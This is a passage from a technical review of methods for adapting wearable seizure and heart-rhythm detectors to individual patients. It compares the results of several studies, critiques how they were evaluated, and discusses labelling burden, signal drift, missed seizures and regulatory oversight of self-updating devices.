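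This raised the average F1 from 34.5% to 48.7% and cut false ventricular alarms from 41 to 13 an hour. Of the 451 patients with a score under both versions, 272 improved, 92 stayed the same and 87 (19%) got worse. Nearly all the gain came from using the patient's own beats. A correction built from everyone else's patch recordings added only 0.5 points, and one taken from a random other patient made the network 4.7 points worse than no adaptation. Kim works for HUINNO, a Korean company, but finalized the method before running it on these recordings, and ran it only once.

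Adapting only one class can make a detector worse. When Kim moved only the normal prototype, sensitivity for supraventricular beats fell from 61% to 18%, because the normal prototype was now closer to those beats. A seizure detector that updates only its model of the patient's background could miss faint seizures for the same reason. A patient who is in AF when they first put on the device has no normal rhythm for the detector to adapt to, and a detector that treats the first minutes as normal would learn to ignore the arrhythmia.

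### Fine-tuning the last layers

With somewhat more labelled data, developers can retrain part of the detector. They usually freeze the early layers, which turn the signal into features, and retrain only the last one or two.

Sysoykova, Haslgrübler and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Few-Shot Learning for Epileptic Seizure Detection Under Privacy Constraints*, adapted a detector to each of 28 patients using hospital scalp EEG, with the patients divided among four simulated hospitals. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own recordings and sends only the network's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Here each hospital used a mix weighted 80% to its own parameters and 20% to the average. Only a small final classifier could change, and it trained on five labelled five-second segments per patient. Balanced accuracy was 0.53, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.91 at the four hospitals,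 averaging 0.77.

That figure is weak evidence about seizure alarms. The six classes in the data are three kinds of abnormal discharge, eye movements, other artifacts and background, and the paper's numbered "seizure types" seem to include eye movements and artifacts. Each patient also supplied ten more labelled segments for choosing the model, so the method used 15 labels per patient instead of five. Training of the shared network stopped when its score on the group containing these 28 patients stopped improving. Above all, Sysoykova and colleagues give no score for the unadapted network on the same segments, so the gain from personalisation is unknown.

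*Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines* does report that comparison. The researchers started with a general detector and retrained it on one seizure from the patient plus ten times as many background windows. To stop the detector from losing what it had learned from other people, they minimised

average loss on the patient's windows + μ × ‖W − W₀‖²

where W₀ holds the general detector's parameters and W the adapted ones. A large μ keeps the detector close to the general one, and a small μ lets the patient's few windows dominate. They tested 15 patients from SeizeIT1, whose behind-the-ear electrodes were connected to hospital equipment, and set the thresholds to give all the detectors about the same sensitivity.

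| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, trained on other patients | 63.0% | 57.5% | 48.6% | 12.0 |
| Personal, trained on one seizure only | 62.5% | 41.4% | 34.7% | 26.2 |
| General, then adapted | 63.2% | 60.1% | 52.3% | 5.2 |

Adaptation more than halved the false alarms, but F1 rose by only 3.7 points. The adapted detector was the best of the three for nine patients and worse than the general one for five (numbers 33, 65, 78, 82 and 99). If adaptation had no effect and each of those 14 results were a coin toss, nine or more would favour the adapted detector about one time in five. The general detector already worked well for most of those five patients, with an F1 above 60%, and one seizure was a poor replacement for what it had learned from everyone else.

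Those patients needed a larger μ. Choosing the best μ for each patient would have raised the average F1 to 58.2%, but finding it required the test results, which a wearer's device would not have. It might be sensible to adapt only when the general detector is doing badly, though checking that also requires labelled seizures.

The adapted detector was also small enough for a wearable, with about 20,000 parameters. An older method, the adaptive support vector machine, has 1.37 million, largely because it stores windows from the original training patients. Storing those patients' data also raises a privacy problem.

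In *ADAPTOOD*, Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt a network to a new dataset instead of a new person. They trained it to recognise AF in the handheld recordings of CinC2017, then fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 examples from each of several other sources. Their program measures how much the new data differ from the old and uses the result to set how many layers to retrain. When classifying single beats from the MIT-BIH database as healthy or not healthy, the adapted network was 95.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the best competing method and 90.6% for the same network trained only on the small sample.

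These tasks differ from the original one, so there is no unadapted score for comparison. The 1,000 training beats and the 21,892 test beats probably come from the same 47 people. The formula also oddly calls for retraining fewer layers when the new data differ more, although the paper warns that too little adaptation hurts when the difference is large. *ADAPTOOD* is more relevant to a company that changes its sensor and can collect a few hundred new labels than to an individual wearer.

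### Updating again and again

A detector adapted once may become less accurate as the patient changes. Continual learning keeps retraining it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains only on this week's signal, nearly all of it background, loses its ability to recognise seizures. The usual defence is a replay buffer, a small store of old examples that the network trains on again alongside new ones.

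Shahbazinia, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization on a Budget*, built such a system, EpiSMART, and tested it on the hospital scalp EEG in CHB-MIT. It works like this:

1. A network trained on the other patients adapts to the first labelled hour of the new patient's recording.
2. As new four-second windows arrive, the program stores those that the network classifies as seizure and those on which it is uncertain.
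3. After 15 stored windows, a specialist labels them.
4. The network retrains on the buffer, which holds one hour of signal, up to half of it seizure.
5. When the buffer is full, new windows replace old ones at random, but the program protects seizures if it has too few.

The program measures uncertainty by entropy, with a limit so low that a window exceeds it unless the network gives one class a probability above 99.9999%. Neural networks often give probabilities that high, so the specialist still gets only a few windows.

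| Method | F1 | False alarms per day | Labelled signal per day | Updates per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.3% | 7.1 | None | None |
| Update every hour | 70.8% | 5.2 | All of it | 24 |
| EpiSMART | 69.7% | 1.7 | 6.5 minutes | 6.3 |
| Same effort, windows chosen at random | 49.0% | 20.8 | 6.6 minutes | 6.3 |

The last row shows that an update can make the detector worse. Randomly chosen windows pushed useful examples out of the buffer, and false alarms almost tripled compared with not updating the network. More labels didn't necessarily help either. When Shahbazinia and colleagues added a minute of surrounding signal to each chosen window, the labelling rose from about 5 to 38 minutes a day and F1 fell slightly.

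The labelling figure leaves out the first hour, which adds roughly 35 minutes a day over the test because the recordings average about 41 hours per patient. Shahbazinia and colleagues also arranged each patient's data to begin with a seizure, but a real wearer might go weeks before having one. They chose the two main settings based on results from the same patients. They report only averages, so it isn't clear whether detection got worse for any patient. Under this design, a seizure that the network confidently classifies as background never reaches the specialist.

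### Testing on the patient's later recordings

A common way to test a personal detector is to leave out one seizure at a time. Pale and colleagues point out that this trains the detector on seizures that came after the test seizure as well as before it. They recommend time-series cross-validation, in which the detector trains on the first recording and tests on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. *SeFEF* (2025), a framework for evaluating seizure forecasts, calls this pseudo-prospective evaluation because it uses old data to imitate a real trial.

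In SzCORE, Dan and colleagues allow the training set either to keep growing or to stay the same size by dropping the oldest recordings. Comparing the two gives a simple check for drift. If a detector trained on the latest month beats one trained on the whole year, the older recordings are making detection worse.

A fair test of personalisation would go as follows:

1. Sort each patient's recordings by date. Adapt on the earliest and test on the later ones, with a gap of several hours between them.
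2. Keep every window of a seizure on the same side, for the reason given for window-level splits.
3. Choose all settings on other patients, including μ, the number of updates and the rule for the threshold, by running the same procedure on them.
4. Score the general detector on the same later recordings, once as it is and once with a personal threshold. If the threshold alone gives most of the gain, the labelled seizures were hardly worth collecting.
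5. Publish sensitivity and false alarms for each patient before and after, and include patients who had too few seizures to adapt.

Few studies manage all of this:

| Study | Adapts on earlier data only | Settings from other patients | Unadapted score on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines* | No, trains on each seizure in turn | Except the thresholds | Yes |
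| Shahbazinia and colleagues | Yes, after rearranging the data | No | Yes |
| Sysoykova and colleagues | Not stated | No | No |

Seizure-free data needs to be split between training and testing as carefully as seizures. *Deep learning from wristband sensor data* (2019), a study of seizure forecasting, describes a leave-one-out test that divided the seizure-free segments at random, so neighbouring stretches of the same day could end up in both training and test data. The study also ran a time-ordered test.

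### Waiting for seizures and labelling them

Collecting five labelled seizures from a patient who has one a month takes five months on average. If the seizures come at random, the wait will usually be between seven weeks and ten months. If the patient notices only half of them, the average wait doubles to ten months. During the wait, the patient depends on the general detector.

Research datasets make it look easier than it is to collect enough seizures from one patient. CHB-MIT has an average of 7.6 seizures per patient because doctors recorded people with frequent seizures who had come off their medication. Even on a ward, many patients have too few. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines* required five seizures per patient, and only 15 of the 42 people in SeizeIT1 had that many. The wristband study needed only two per patient for its leave-one-out test, but that still limited the analysis to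 50 people. Some wearers will never have enough, including people whose medication works well and who want the device in case of one convulsion a year. They can only use methods that need no labels, such as a personal threshold.

A specialist must also label 6.5 minutes of signal a day for EpiSMART, which adds up to about 39 hours a year for each wearer. A service with 1,000 wearers would have to label 108 hours of EEG every day. Labelling requests come about six times a day, and the detector doesn't improve until a specialist answers.

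Diary labels take less work to collect but are unreliable. In the test of the complete SeizeIT2 system, only 60% of diary entries matched a real seizure. At that rate, five entries have an 8% chance of all being correct, and on average two are wrong. When there are only a few labels, each wrong one can have a large effect. In the prototype example, an ordinary window at (1, 1) has a 2% probability of being a seizure. If a mistaken diary entry adds a third "seizure" at (0, −1), the seizure prototype moves to (2, 1) and the probability for the same window rises to 50%. Seizures the patient didn't notice cause the opposite error, because they go into the training data as background. A specialist could check the signal around each diary entry, which takes much less time than reading whole days of recording, but this fails when the worn electrodes show no clear pattern.

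### Keeping an adapted detector working

Signals can drift within minutes. Kim tried comparing each beat interval with the patient's average over the first five minutes. In one half-hour recording where the heart rate later rose, this produced 279 false supraventricular beats, compared with 8 when the program used the last few beats as its reference. Over months, signals can also drift because electrodes wear out, medication changes or a child grows. There is little evidence on these slower changes, because CHB-MIT covers less than two days per patient, which is too short to test whether EpiSMART would still work after a year. The ECG network that Thiebaud and colleagues tested recognised people far less reliably after almost a year, so what a detector learns about one patient may also go out of date.

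Adapting a detector to one patient can reduce false alarms and raise F1 while causing it to miss more seizures. Suppose a patient has ten seizures. The general detector finds eight and raises 12 false alarms, for an F1 of 53%. After adaptation it finds six and raises two false alarms, and F1 rises to 67%. The wearer will probably be happier with the device, although it now misses twice as many seizures. For a person who lives alone and relies on it during convulsions, that is a bad trade. Shahbazinia and colleagues report F1 and false alarms but not sensitivity, so their results can't rule out a similar increase in missed seizures.

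At home, a loss of sensitivity would take much longer to notice than a rise in false alarms, which becomes obvious within days. Telling a sensitivity of 80% from one of 50% takes about 14 seizures, or more than a year for a patient who has one a month, and someone has to know that all 14 happened. It therefore seems safer to let a device adjust itself to a patient's background within narrow limits, and to require a specialist's approval for any change that could affect which seizures it detects.

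A device that retrains itself is also no longer the one the regulator assessed, and two people with the same model of device may soon be wearing different detectors. In the United States, the FDA can approve a maker's plan for future changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. The plan could specify which parameters may change, what test each update must pass, and when the device returns to the general version. The maker should keep the general version running in the background on the same signal. This takes little computation, and the wearer's doctor can compare the two sets of alarms to see what the adaptation has changed.
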